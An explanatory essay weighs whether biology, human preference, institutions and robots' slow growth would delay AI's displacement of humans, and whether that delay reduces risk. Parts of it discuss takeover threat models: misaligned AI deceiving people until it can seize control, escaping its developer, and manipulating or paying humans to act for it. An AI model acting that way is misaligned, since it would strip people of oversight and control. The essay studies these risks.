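# Whether human biology, attachments and institutions would slow the displacement of humans by AI, and whether the delay would make us safer

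## What the claim is, and what would make delay a safety factor

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do some of the work and make some of the decisions that people used to. Displacement is the replacement of humans by AI in work, in decisions or in control over society. Some researchers expect it to continue until humans have no real say in what happens to them. Others expect people and their institutions to slow it, because bodies and habits change slowly, customers often want to deal with another person, hospitals and courts take years to alter a procedure, and workers and voters sometimes reject changes outright. Many who expect this delay also find it reassuring.

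Delay is a safety factor only if it lowers the probability or severity of a catastrophe. A slow process can end as badly as a fast one, so the claim that delay would make us safer needs its own argument, beyond evidence that displacement would be slow.

### Origins of the idea

The worry that machines will displace humans, and the hope that something will slow them, are both older than computers. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius", under the heading *Darwin Among the Machines*. Butler thought that people were creating their own successors. He argued that usefulness to humans did for machines what natural selection does for animals, and that in time man would be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, probably in some comfort. He thought machines were held back by their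 need for humans to feed, repair and reproduce them, but he did not expect this dependence to last for ever, because people had every interest in building machines that build machines.

The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine at once. Butler added that if anyone objects that this is impossible, the servitude has already begun. This is a demanding test of reversibility, under which a society controls its machines only as long as it could still get rid of them.

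In the novel *Erewhon* (1872), which grew out of the letter, Butler imagined a country that had passed the test. Some four hundred years before the story, a professor convinced the Erewhonians that machines would supplant the human race. They destroyed all machinery in use for less than 271 years, a cutoff they reached by haggling, and banned further invention. The narrator finds the wreckage in a museum, where a magistrate takes his watch. The refusal worked, but it held the country back. The narrator judges the Erewhonians to be about as advanced as Europeans of the twelfth or thirteenth century. They also live behind a mountain range, cut off from countries that kept their machines.

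In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme, Alan Turing (1951) expected great opposition to thinking machines, not least from intellectuals afraid for their jobs. He still thought people should expect machines to take control "at some stage", as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, because machines do not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. As Turing saw, strong resistance is compatible with an eventual loss of control. Resistance affects when that loss happens, but whether it also changes the outcome depends on what people do with the extra time.

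### Slow, stopping short, or reversible

The strongest modern form of the claim is in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish four stages that people often conflate. Invention produces new AI methods, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread through society, which may require new laws, new norms and differently organised firms. Each stage has its own speed limits, and a breakthrough in methods does not remove the limits on later stages. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large economic effects to take decades, even if methods improve arbitrarily fast. They expect people to stay in control throughout and to spend a growing share of their work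 supervising AI.

Two qualifications in the essay matter for estimating catastrophic risk. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they take to be the median outcome and give no probabilities, whereas a risk estimate depends heavily on the worst outcomes and how likely they are. They also say they do not know what comes after the world they describe.

The claim can mean that displacement will be slow, will stop before it is complete, or will remain reversible. These meanings are easy to confuse, and each would affect a different part of a risk estimate.

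If displacement is merely slow, the same catastrophe may still arrive later unless someone uses the delay to prevent it. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic writing as oliviahelens grants that AI's effects may come gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is logically right, because effects that start gradually could later either level off or accelerate sharply. But it weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's case less than it seems to, because their case rests on a mechanism as well as on the early record. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that many limits on the power of AI lie outside the systems, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. The dispute is then about whether those limits persist once AI can itself build the products, train the staff and reorganise the firm.

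If displacement is never complete, some roles stay with humans permanently. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that automation makes the output of a task cheap, and that people then move to tasks machines do not yet do, including tasks that do not exist today. Human labour would then keep some value even if machines did everything that people do now. Their argument is only about labour, so it could hold even if everybody had a job but little influence.

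Reversibility would protect people the most, because if they could always undo displacement that had gone wrong, they could recover even when it had been fast and complete. But this reading of the claim has the least argument behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", which is partly a forecast and partly advice. The ability to go back can also weaken unnoticed, since skills fade without practice and firms close departments they no longer need.

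### Work, decisions and control

The kinds of displacement can differ greatly in extent, as an invented example shows. A hospital with 300 doctors buys a system that recommends diagnoses and treatments. Ten years later it still has 300 doctors, so there has been no displacement from work. Patients like to see doctors, the law requires a doctor's signature, and the union has a good contract.

In the first year, the doctors formed their own view before comparing it with the system's recommendation. By the third year, most of them just followed the recommendation, because the system was usually right and the queue was long. They also had to explain any error they made by overriding the system, but not errors they made by following it. The system was now in effect making the decisions, although the staff list hadn't changed.

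Control is something further, the power to set the aims and to change course. In the hospital, that means deciding which patients count as urgent, what a small chance of recovery is worth, and whether to switch the system off. If the hospital cannot get through a night without the system, and nobody there can change how it ranks patients, the hospital has lost control as well. This may have happened abruptly, in the month when the managers let the old on-call rota lapse. If the same happens in banks, ministries and armies, humans lose control over society while the employment statistics barely change.

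People can also lose jobs without humanity losing control of anything, as with the substantial job losses that Narayanan and Kapoor note among copywriters and translators. Employment is therefore a poor measure of control, whether it falls or holds steady, so a calm labour market doesn't show that humans remain in control.

Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known defenders of the view that AI will spread slowly, accept much of this and do not claim that slow diffusion protects against every risk. Their guide describes the economic and safety arguments as largely separate, so a reader can coherently accept one and reject the other. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they give slow diffusion as the reason to expect slow effects on jobs. For deliberate misuse, they rely instead on the balance between attack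 and defence and on society's ability to absorb harm and recover. An attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

### Five sources of delay

Narayanan wrote in slides for a World Bank conference that "adoption happens at human speed". At least five human factors could keep it at that speed. Biology slows displacement because people's brains and bodies limit how fast they learn, and because machines still need human hands to build and repair them. Preference for humans is the willingness to choose a human, or to pay more for one, when a machine could do the same job. Attachment is an emotional bond, and it may slow displacement or speed it up, since people can form one with an AI system as well as with each other. Institutional delay is the time that firms, professions, courts and governments need to change how they work. Organised resistance is deliberate collective action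 against displacement, such as strikes, bans, moratoriums and refusing orders.

Several of these factors mainly protect jobs. A patient's wish to see a human doctor keeps the doctor employed, but it gives the doctor no reason to disagree with the software's recommendations.

### The two dangers

In a sudden takeover, AI systems quickly seize control against human wishes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual scenario, in which misaligned systems (those with aims other than the ones people want them to have) act abruptly to gain a decisive advantage, possibly after a period of deception. The risk depends on how capable the most advanced systems are and what they can reach. The number of firms that have adopted AI matters only if a takeover requires AI that is already in place across society, for instance in power grids or military command. Slow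 adoption would then deny AI systems the means to take over, but it would do very little if a few systems in one data centre were enough.

In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence step by step because AI replaces them in the economy, in culture and in the state. This can happen without a plot or a seizure of power. The claim that delay makes us safer is most likely to hold for this risk, because displacement is itself the danger, and whatever slows the displacement of humans from decisions and control also slows the danger.

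Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, humans keep their wealth and may even grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks. In the absolute kind, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. Relative disempowerment can look like prosperity for a long time, and a slower change may be harder to notice. Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly that the loss will become "effectively irreversible", based on an argument about competition. They also suggest that the chance to reverse it might disappear early, because people stop investing in a human skill once they expect machines to take over the task, even before the machines arrive. If that is right, displacement could be slow by every ordinary measure and still fail Butler's test.

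### How delay could protect

Delay could help by giving people time to learn, by leaving points at which someone can refuse, and by keeping early failures small.

Learning from failure has a fairly good record. In the Flash Crash of 2010, share prices fell suddenly, probably in part because of automated trading. The crash led to new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices drop too fast. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how much developers could increase driving on real roads at each stage. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped physicians with false alerts. Its training data included whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics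 for sepsis, which happens only after someone suspects the disease.

People could find that fault because they had a way of identifying sepsis without the tool. After ten years of following the machine, doctors in the invented hospital might have no such way. So the time for learning can end well before the doctors lose their jobs, once nobody forms an independent judgement any more. The lessons learned from weak systems must also carry over to strong ones. They carry over poorly to a strong system that behaves well until it has a real chance of winning, and scenarios of sudden takeover often involve this sort of deception.

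If a new capability must pass through a long chain of decisions before it affects society, people can refuse it at many points. Somebody has to license the product, buy it, connect it to the records and act on its output, and each of them can decline. The protection can be large if the refusals are independent. Suppose that a harmful deployment needs five approvals and that each approver has a 30 per cent chance of stopping it. The deployment then gets through about 17 per cent of the time (0.7^5). If all five approvers rely on the same safety report from the vendor and so make the same decision, it gets through 70 per cent of the time. These numbers are made up, but the difference between them shows why counting veto points is not enough to judge the protection. Approvers must also be able to refuse in practice, which is hard for a manager whose competitors have all said yes.

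Early failures do less harm when few people depend on the system that fails. A defective diagnostic tool in ten hospitals harms far fewer patients than the same tool in five thousand, provided someone finds the defect before more hospitals adopt the tool. Limited use reduces harms that grow with the number of users, but it doesn't prevent harms that a single use can cause, such as when an attacker needs only one capable model, or when a system could escape control inside the company that built it.

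Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in all three protections depends on the premise that AI's risks arise during deployment, not development. This premise looks sound for gradual disempowerment, because AI can't displace people unless someone uses it, but whether it also holds for sudden takeover is the point in dispute.

An assessment of the claim should therefore begin by measuring how long each source of delay would hold up displacement, and whether it affects work, decisions or control. The next step is to check whether each delay would last under competition, since a firm or state that waits may lose ground to one that does not. The third is to look for dangers that the delay would not postpone. Working out how much the remaining delay changes the risk then requires some estimate of what people would do with the extra years, because unused years would mostly postpone the danger without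 reducing it.

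## Judging the delay that comes from human biology and from machines' need for human hands

The slow pace of humans and machines' need for human hands are separate reasons to expect biology to slow displacement, though people who expect this delay often treat them as one. Either can end while the other remains. An insurer that uses software to process every claim but keeps its electricians no longer moves at human pace, although it still depends on human hands.

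### Slow people and fast machines

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, thought that human slowness was the danger. He was defending Butler's warning from critics who assumed that humans could always interfere with a machine they had built. Wiener argued that a machine can escape its owners through speed alone, without being cleverer than they are. If it finishes a task before anyone understands what it is doing, people can still criticise the result, but too late to change it. He compared this to a driver who sees a wall but hits it before he can brake. As a small piece of evidence, he noted that after 10 to 20 hours of play, programs that learned checkers could beat the person who had programmed them.

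An off switch solves less of this problem than it seems to. Wiener pointed out that people use feedback to control their actions, so they need information as well as strength. Patients with locomotor ataxia have healthy muscles but fall over because they cannot feel where their legs are. Similarly, the owner of a bottle factory set to maximum output can stop the machines whenever he likes, but he may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped them six months earlier.

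Human slowness delays displacement only where the machine has to wait for a person, and biology doesn't determine whether an institution makes it wait. A bank can require a person to read each case before its software moves money, which limits the bank to that person's reading speed. If the bank instead lets the software move the money and report afterward, a slower reader only falls further behind.

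*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Dan Hendrycks, 2023), which argues that competition favours selfish AI systems, estimates that microprocessors run roughly a million to a billion times faster than human neurons. At the lower figure, one second for a person equals a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, for a machine.

The sum is right, but it relies on the speed at which a chip switches, which is a poor measure of how fast a model thinks because a model needs an enormous number of chip operations for every word it produces. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a lower figure. He expected powerful AI, meaning systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Even at that speed, a human overseer would struggle to keep up. In the 63 hours between six on Friday evening and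 nine on Monday morning, such a system would get through between 26 days and almost nine months of uninterrupted human thinking.

Hendrycks also compares the length of generations. A new human takes nine months to produce and about twenty years to raise and educate, whereas he imagines several generations of AI within minutes. That could be true of copying a system or editing its code, but training a new one from scratch currently takes months, as Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025) note in *The Industrial Explosion*. At four months per training run, sixty generations of AI would fit into one human upbringing. This is far fewer than the millions per lifetime that Hendrycks mentions, but human biology still could not keep up.

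The pressure to remove the human step is already visible in software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that human review had become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change first. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. These are Anthropic's own figures. People there still review code, but the company has a reason to cut back human review whenever it delays a change.

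Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree while an army keeps cutting down his forest. Human slowness doesn't protect us by itself, but it can delay decisions for a long time if a law or a stubborn manager makes the machine wait.

### Limits that faster thinking does not remove

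Some of the delay would not come from people. Amodei's 2024 essay lists what would hold back even millions of brilliant AI systems working together: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, the laws of physics, and human constraints such as regulations and habits. Cell cultures take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and studies of people can take years or decades. Many experiments also have to run in sequence, because each depends on the result of the one before.

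Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, describes how much such steps limit the overall speedup. If a fraction p of a job speeds up by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/s). Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, four of them spent thinking and six spent waiting for cells and patients. Thinking a hundred times faster cuts the four years to about two weeks, but the drug still takes just over six years.

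To do better, researchers have to shorten the six years themselves. They can run experiments in parallel, reduce the number they need, or look for drugs that work so well that regulators can approve them quickly. Amodei expected all of this to happen. He noted that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and thought two months would have been enough. He guessed that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He was very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments and equipment need some minimum number of attempts.

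Amodei has since become less reassuring about how much time this gives people. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he repeats his definition of powerful AI, including the remark that the response time of the physical world may limit it. But he doubts that moving to manual jobs will protect workers for long. He argues that machines already do much of the physical work in factories, and that powerful AI would speed up the development of robots and then control them. This is mostly a change of emphasis, since he wrote in 2024 that intelligence would gradually find ways around the other limits. Anthropic's 2026 account gives slightly more weight to delay. It says that bottlenecks will still set the pace of change for most people, because even a very intelligent system would have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use.

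How much these limits reduce risk depends on what a dangerous system would be trying to do. Breaking into computers, stealing money or misleading voters requires no cell cultures or construction. Building an army of robots would require factories, and a new factory usually takes one to two years to build, though very ambitious projects have finished in less than one. The human constraints on Amodei's list are weaker still, because they bind only a system that respects them. A legal requirement for clinical trials, for example, would not slow down an AI system that was willing to break the law.

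### What machines still need people for

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described how machines' need for human hands might end, through a process he called a genetic takeover. He borrowed the term from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had proposed that the first living things were clay crystals, which used organic molecules until the molecules could copy themselves and no longer needed the clay. Moravec thought culture was taking over from human genes in a similar way. People get most of their knowledge from other people, not from their DNA, and this cultural inheritance grows far faster than bodies evolve. So far it has needed human minds to absorb it and human hands to act on it, but once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, it can continue without either. Moravec welcomed the prospect and thought of the machines as humanity's children.

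The clay theory has never won general acceptance, and the analogy can't be used to estimate dates. But in the theory, clay was essential at first and the molecules later did without it. Similarly, machines' need for people today is weak evidence of how long that need will last.

AI systems currently need people in at least three ways, and a walkout would affect each on a different timescale. Data centres need constant electricity, which depends on people who run power stations, deliver fuel and repair lines after storms. If all of them stopped work, most data centres would probably shut down within days, once their backup fuel ran out. Chips, fans and cables fail constantly, so a data centre without technicians to replace them would gradually lose capacity. A halt in chip-making would take longest to have an effect. The most advanced factories depend on specialist engineers and on lithography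 machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, knows how to build. Without them AI could not expand, but existing chips might run for years. People who hoped to use this dependence as leverage would therefore have the most in the power grid and, in the short run, the least in chip-making.

Robots already do some physical work. Davidson and Hadshar cite an industry count of about four million robots in the world's factories, many of them arms that repeat a movement in a space arranged for them. *Beyond chatbots* (2025), an article from the Swiss business school IMD, describes a plant near Mount Fuji where the manufacturer FANUC has used robots to assemble other robots without human supervision since 2001. Even if this description is right, assembly is only the last step in making a robot, after the work of mines, steelworks, motor factories and chip plants. The world's stock of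 robots most recently took six years to double, so unattended assembly has not led to rapid growth.

Work in unfamiliar and untidy places is much harder to automate. Moravec observed in the same book that it is easier to make a computer play checkers like an adult than to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He thought this was because perception and movement had evolved over a far longer time than abstract reasoning. Davidson and Hadshar add a more practical reason, which is that offices produce huge amounts of data about how people do their work, while data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. They estimate that manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by May 2025. Almost all of these were companion and social robots, which were not designed for jobs like repairing a transformer.

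As of autumn 2026, general-purpose robot workers are still a forecast. In June Anthropic wrote that robotics "might quickly follow" AI that can improve itself. In August Damon Binder predicted in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that robots would proliferate if AI could do the cognitive work that humans do. Both expect rapid change to follow an advance that AI has not yet made.

### How fast robots could multiply

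Davidson and Hadshar use "industrial explosion" to mean a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Their paper is, by their own description, a rough research note. To estimate how fast the loop would start, they assume today's physical technology and abundant AI that can control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

One of their methods compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, US manufacturing added value equal to a little under half of its physical capital (2.6/5.4). If all that output went into more factories, the capital would double in about two years. They think better management by AI could shorten this by a factor of 2 to 4, to a year or less.

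The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's productivity, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the stock of robots that quickly would require building new factories within weeks. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human planning lowers it to about one year.

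Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first doubling would take roughly a year, although they give "a few years" in an appendix. Binder reaches a similar figure from US industry data in a 2026 article, but this is hardly independent confirmation, because Davidson and Hadshar credit him with suggesting the first of their methods. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years at times of high demand, so a doubling time of one to three years doesn't seem absurd.

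Growth would also speed up with experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. Going from 100,000 humanoid robots to a billion takes a little over 13 doublings. The table shows how many years that would take under their assumptions, counting "a few" years as three.

| First doubling takes | Growth rate doubles after every doubling | After every 3 doublings | After every 5 doublings |
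|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| 3 years | 6 years | 17 years | 25 years |

At the recent rate of one doubling every six years, the same growth would take 80 years. The fastest cases deserve the least weight, because a single slow component, such as transformers or chip-making equipment, could hold up everything else. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge this, although they guess that raw materials will not be the obstacle. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss doubling times as short as a week, but nobody has built anything that complex so fast. The closest examples are biological, such as rat populations, which can double in about six weeks.

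All of these times start only once AI can control robots well, and nobody knows when that will be. After that, machines might need human hands for between several years and a few decades. That is long enough to matter in a risk estimate, though much shorter than the generations people sometimes imagine. Running AI's own supply chain would take far fewer than a billion robots, so the need for human hands could end there first.

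### Indispensable and under orders

In the meantime, people might do a great deal of physical work directed by AI. Davidson and Hadshar describe an early stage in which workers wear sensors, perhaps just a phone with a camera and microphone, and an AI system follows what they do and advises each of them in real time. It also uses the data to reorganise whole factories and coordinate large projects. None of this requires better robots, so it could begin before they exist.

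Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output would rise about tenfold. They get a factor of 2 from bringing ordinary workers closer to the best, 3 from running firms as well as the top ones are run, and 2 from office workers moving into manual jobs because their thinking is no longer useful. These multiply to 12, which they round down. The factor of 3 is probably the shakiest, since successful firms may also have better equipment or easier markets, which good advice can't provide. Even if the gain were only threefold, employers would have a strong reason to adopt the system. Workers in this economy would take orders all day, though they would be indispensable and possibly well paid.

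People can be indispensable without being in control, as slaves, serfs and conscripts were. Machines' need for people gives people leverage only if they can withhold their work. Enough of them must refuse together, know which work matters, and be able to live without the wages, and nobody else must step in to replace them.

An AI that directs workers could undermine every one of these conditions. A system that tracks each worker's movements can detect a slowdown early and send the task elsewhere. A worker who gets one instruction at a time may never learn the overall purpose of the work. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei responds to the objection that AI without a body could not take over. He argues that an AI system could manipulate or pay large numbers of people to act for it in the physical world, or take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars.

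The formal right to give orders does not guarantee control either, as the example of the doctors in the hypothetical hospital illustrates. Wiener suggested that a clever Greek slave must often have controlled what a less intelligent Roman master did.

Still, machines' dependence on people offers some protection. Amodei thinks that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population, and that its implicit social contract may fail once that need disappears. While people run the power stations, enough of them acting together could cut off the machines' power, much as soldiers and officials have sometimes refused orders. An AI system with long-term aims would also have a reason to keep people alive, since killing them would end its own power supply. Davidson and Hadshar note that many routes to an AI takeover involve control of new physical infrastructure, which slow robot production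 would postpone. While it lasts, the need for human hands makes extinction less likely and closes off some routes to a takeover. It does much less to stop AI from making the decisions, because a system that depends on millions of electricians can still direct their work.

### Signs that the delay is ending

The hours of human work that go into each new megawatt of power, rack of chips or robot would be a useful measure of how much machines still need people. The count should cover the whole supply chain, including mining, transport and repair. A rise in robot sales or a video of a humanoid robot folding laundry reveals little about this need. If output grows tenfold while the hours per unit fall by half, machines need five times as much human work as before. If the hours per unit fall towards zero, people lose the leverage that comes from being needed, however many still have jobs elsewhere.

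The clearest evidence that machines no longer need human hands would be a group of power plants, chip factories and robot factories that kept running and expanding for a year or two with no human labour anywhere in the chain. An earlier warning would be the world's stock of robots doubling in under two years, instead of six, while human hours per robot fell sharply.

The delay that comes from human pace could end long before that. An organisation can look for signs of this in its own records by comparing how long people take to approve an AI system's recommendations with how long a careful person would need to read them. If a manager approves a forty-page plan in twenty seconds, the approval no longer slows anything down.

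## Measuring whether people prefer humans to machines

A machine that works at its own pace and needs no human help could still lose customers to a person, because some customers prefer a person. This preference is hard to measure because people usually compare a human with a machine that does the job worse, or that they believe does it worse.

### What would count as evidence

Suppose a family pays an accountant $300 for a tax return that software would prepare for $60. They may like dealing with a person, or think the software makes mistakes. Only the first motive is a preference for humans, and the second should fade as the software improves. To tell them apart, a researcher could offer the family two returns of equal and known quality, truthfully identify the one prepared by a person, and raise its price until the family switched. If they switched when it cost $40 more than the other,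 their preference would be real but far too weak to keep the accountant in business at today's prices.

Researchers study whether people prefer humans to machines through surveys, experiments and records of spending, which can disagree because they measure different things. Survey respondents give up nothing by stating a preference, and they may describe what they want for society rather than what they would choose as customers. Someone can want supermarkets to keep their cashiers and still use the self-checkout, because her own choice won't save anyone's job. Experiments can involve real choices, but usually over small sums and on tasks that suit the laboratory. Spending is the best evidence that people will give something up for a human, but it also depends on quality, habit and law. If a patient sees a doctor because only doctors may prescribe, her visit doesn't show whether she prefers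 a human.

### Aversion and appreciation

Psychologists long assumed that people distrust formulas. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments to find out when people reject a formula that forecasts better than they do. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and forecast how well real past students had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Before the main task, some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own and learned how they had done, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. They earned $1 for each forecast that was close enough.

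Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by betting on the model, against $1.38 by betting on their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who had not. The same thing happened when participants ranked US states by airline passengers, a task on which their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model and a human perform. The model did better in 83 per cent of these cases, but this group was still among the least likely to bet on it. Among those who saw the model do better, the drop in choosing it was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison. Participants lost confidence in the model after seeing it make errors, but seeing humans make larger errors mostly didn't reduce their confidence in humans.

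This is a reaction to machines that have visibly failed, which is narrower than a dislike of machines. Four years later Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite reaction among people who had not yet seen the machine fail. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a second estimate. The measure was the weight that people gave to the advice:

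weight = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if she ignores it and 1 if she adopts it completely. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. All then received the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. Half read that the advice came from an algorithm, and they gave it an average weight of 0.45. The other half read that it came from other participants, and they gave it 0.30 on average. At those averages, a first guess of 143 pounds would move to 152 in the first group and 149 in the second.

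The result held for forecasts of pop chart positions (0.37 against 0.21) and even for guesses about whom a stranger would find attractive (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction experiment's outcome, and the researchers on average expected people to favour human advice. In another experiment, which reused the airline task, 88 per cent of participants chose to stake their bonus on the algorithm rather than on another participant, and 66 per cent chose it over themselves.

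The two sets of findings are compatible. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants turned against the model after seeing it make mistakes, while those who had seen none either preferred it or were indifferent. Both teams found that people are more reluctant to give up their own judgement than a stranger's. This matters for displacement from decision-making because the people who decide whether to use a machine are often the ones whose judgement it would replace. When Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 70 US national security professionals, the professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. With algorithmic advice, they were less accurate than ordinary participants who had listened to it.

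In all these experiments the human alternative was either the participant or a stranger, so we can infer little from them about nurses or teachers whom people know and trust. In earlier work that Logg and colleagues review, people relied on friends more than on software for book and joke recommendations, and people who imagined being patients followed a doctor's recommendation for an operation more often than a computer's. But much of what banks, insurers and ministries need is advice with a checkable answer, and for such advice the experiments give no reason to expect a general dislike of machines to delay displacement.

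Any reluctance to use algorithms may also be easy to overcome. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reported three further studies in which people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output, even slightly. So an organisation could win over its staff by letting them adjust the machine's recommendations a little, while leaving most of the decision to the machine.

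People can also be reluctant to use current AI because they want to protect their reputation. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers in the US to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. They could win a contract extension, which depended on feedback from a human resources evaluator. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they followed it less often and did measurably worse work. An employer who openly rewarded the use of AI could probably remove this source of delay, but might also push workers to follow recommendations they doubted.

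### Which occupations Americans would hand over

The most detailed evidence on what people want to keep human comes from Friis and Riley (2025), *Performance or Principle*, which surveyed Americans about 940 occupations. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* reports that 2,357 adults each rated a sample of occupations twice, first considering AI as it was at the time and then imagining AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost. Comparing the ratings was meant to separate objections to how well AI performs, which should disappear in the second rating, from objections in principle to using it at all, which should remain. Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for a job is wrong whatever the benefits, on a scale from 1 to 7.

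The public supported automating 30 per cent of occupations with AI as it was at the time, and 58 per cent with better and cheaper AI. About 12 per cent, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, stayed off limits on moral grounds. If these all belong to the 42 per cent that never won support, there are about another 30 per cent that people would not support automating even with better and cheaper AI, though they do not consider it morally off limits. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), an article about the study, reposted by a Shanghai university, mentions bakers and nuclear reactor operators among the occupations whose automation people still do not support.

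Clergy had a repugnance score of 5.91, childcare workers 5.86, and marriage and family therapists 5.64. Search marketing strategists, at 2.31, and file clerks, at 2.17, were at the low end. The survey collected 23,570 occupation ratings, or about 25 for each occupation if they were spread evenly. If individual answers typically differed from the average by two points, which is a guess, each score would have a standard error of about 0.4. The difference between clergy and childcare workers could then easily be due to chance, but the gap between either of them and file clerks would be far too large for that.

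These percentages also count occupations rather than jobs. An occupation with a few thousand workers counts as much as one with several million, so the 12 per cent could cover a much larger or smaller share of employment. Friis and Riley found that the occupations where the public resists AI tend to pay better, and that they employ disproportionately many women and White workers. Cashiers and conveyor operators are in what they call latent zones, where the public would accept automation but the technology is not yet ready.

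The second rating relies on imagination, which could mislead in either direction. Riley points out in the reposted article that people were judging automation from a distance and might be less comfortable once it starts. The survey did not ask them about automating their own occupations, where they had most to lose. The research on algorithm aversion also gives reason to expect more resistance than the survey shows, because respondents imagined AI that simply outperformed people, while real customers would see its mistakes.

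But moral objections can weaken. In a survey that Boston University (2022) ran with the polling company Ipsos, Americans aged 18 to 34 were over 30 percentage points more receptive than those over 55 to AI replacing people such as trial judges, journalists and religious leaders. Objections will weaken as younger generations replace older ones if people keep the views of their youth, but may hold if people grow more protective of human roles with age. A single survey can't show which is happening.

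Whether or not that boundary lasts, it applies to replacing people, and few people object to AI as an assistant. According to the reposted article, 94 per cent of respondents supported using current AI to help people do their work, and nearly 96 per cent supported using a more advanced version. The invented hospital used AI this way, and every doctor kept a job while the software came to make the decisions. If the public insists on human therapists but welcomes AI that advises them on every session, therapists will keep their jobs but may not keep exercising their own judgement.

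### The product or the label

Customers may prefer human work because they notice and like how people do the job, or because they value knowing that a person did it. Researchers can use blind comparisons to distinguish these reasons. They show people human and machine work without naming the maker, then show it again, or to other people, with a label that may be true or false.

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery compared readers' responses to human and AI poems in a 2024 study, *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*. They had ChatGPT 3.5, already an old model, write in the style of ten well-known poets, and they did not select its best poems. The 1,634 readers who had to guess which poems were human got 46.6 per cent right, slightly below chance. In a second experiment, with 696 readers, those told nothing about authorship rated the AI poems higher overall than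 the human ones. Readers who believed that a poem came from AI rated it lower, whoever had written it, so the preference for human poetry among these mostly non-expert readers came entirely from the label.

Logg and colleagues also tested the effect of labels, since the advice in their experiments was identical, but people relied on it more when it was labelled as a machine's. A human label therefore makes people value a poem more but trust an estimate of someone's weight less. People seem to prefer a human when the work is meant to express something and a machine when it is meant to be accurate.

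Results for conversation resemble those for poetry. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people held five-minute text chats with a human and a machine at the same time and then said which was the human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, they picked it 73 per cent of the time. This shows that people couldn't tell the two apart in a short chat, but the study didn't test which they would rather talk to if they knew.

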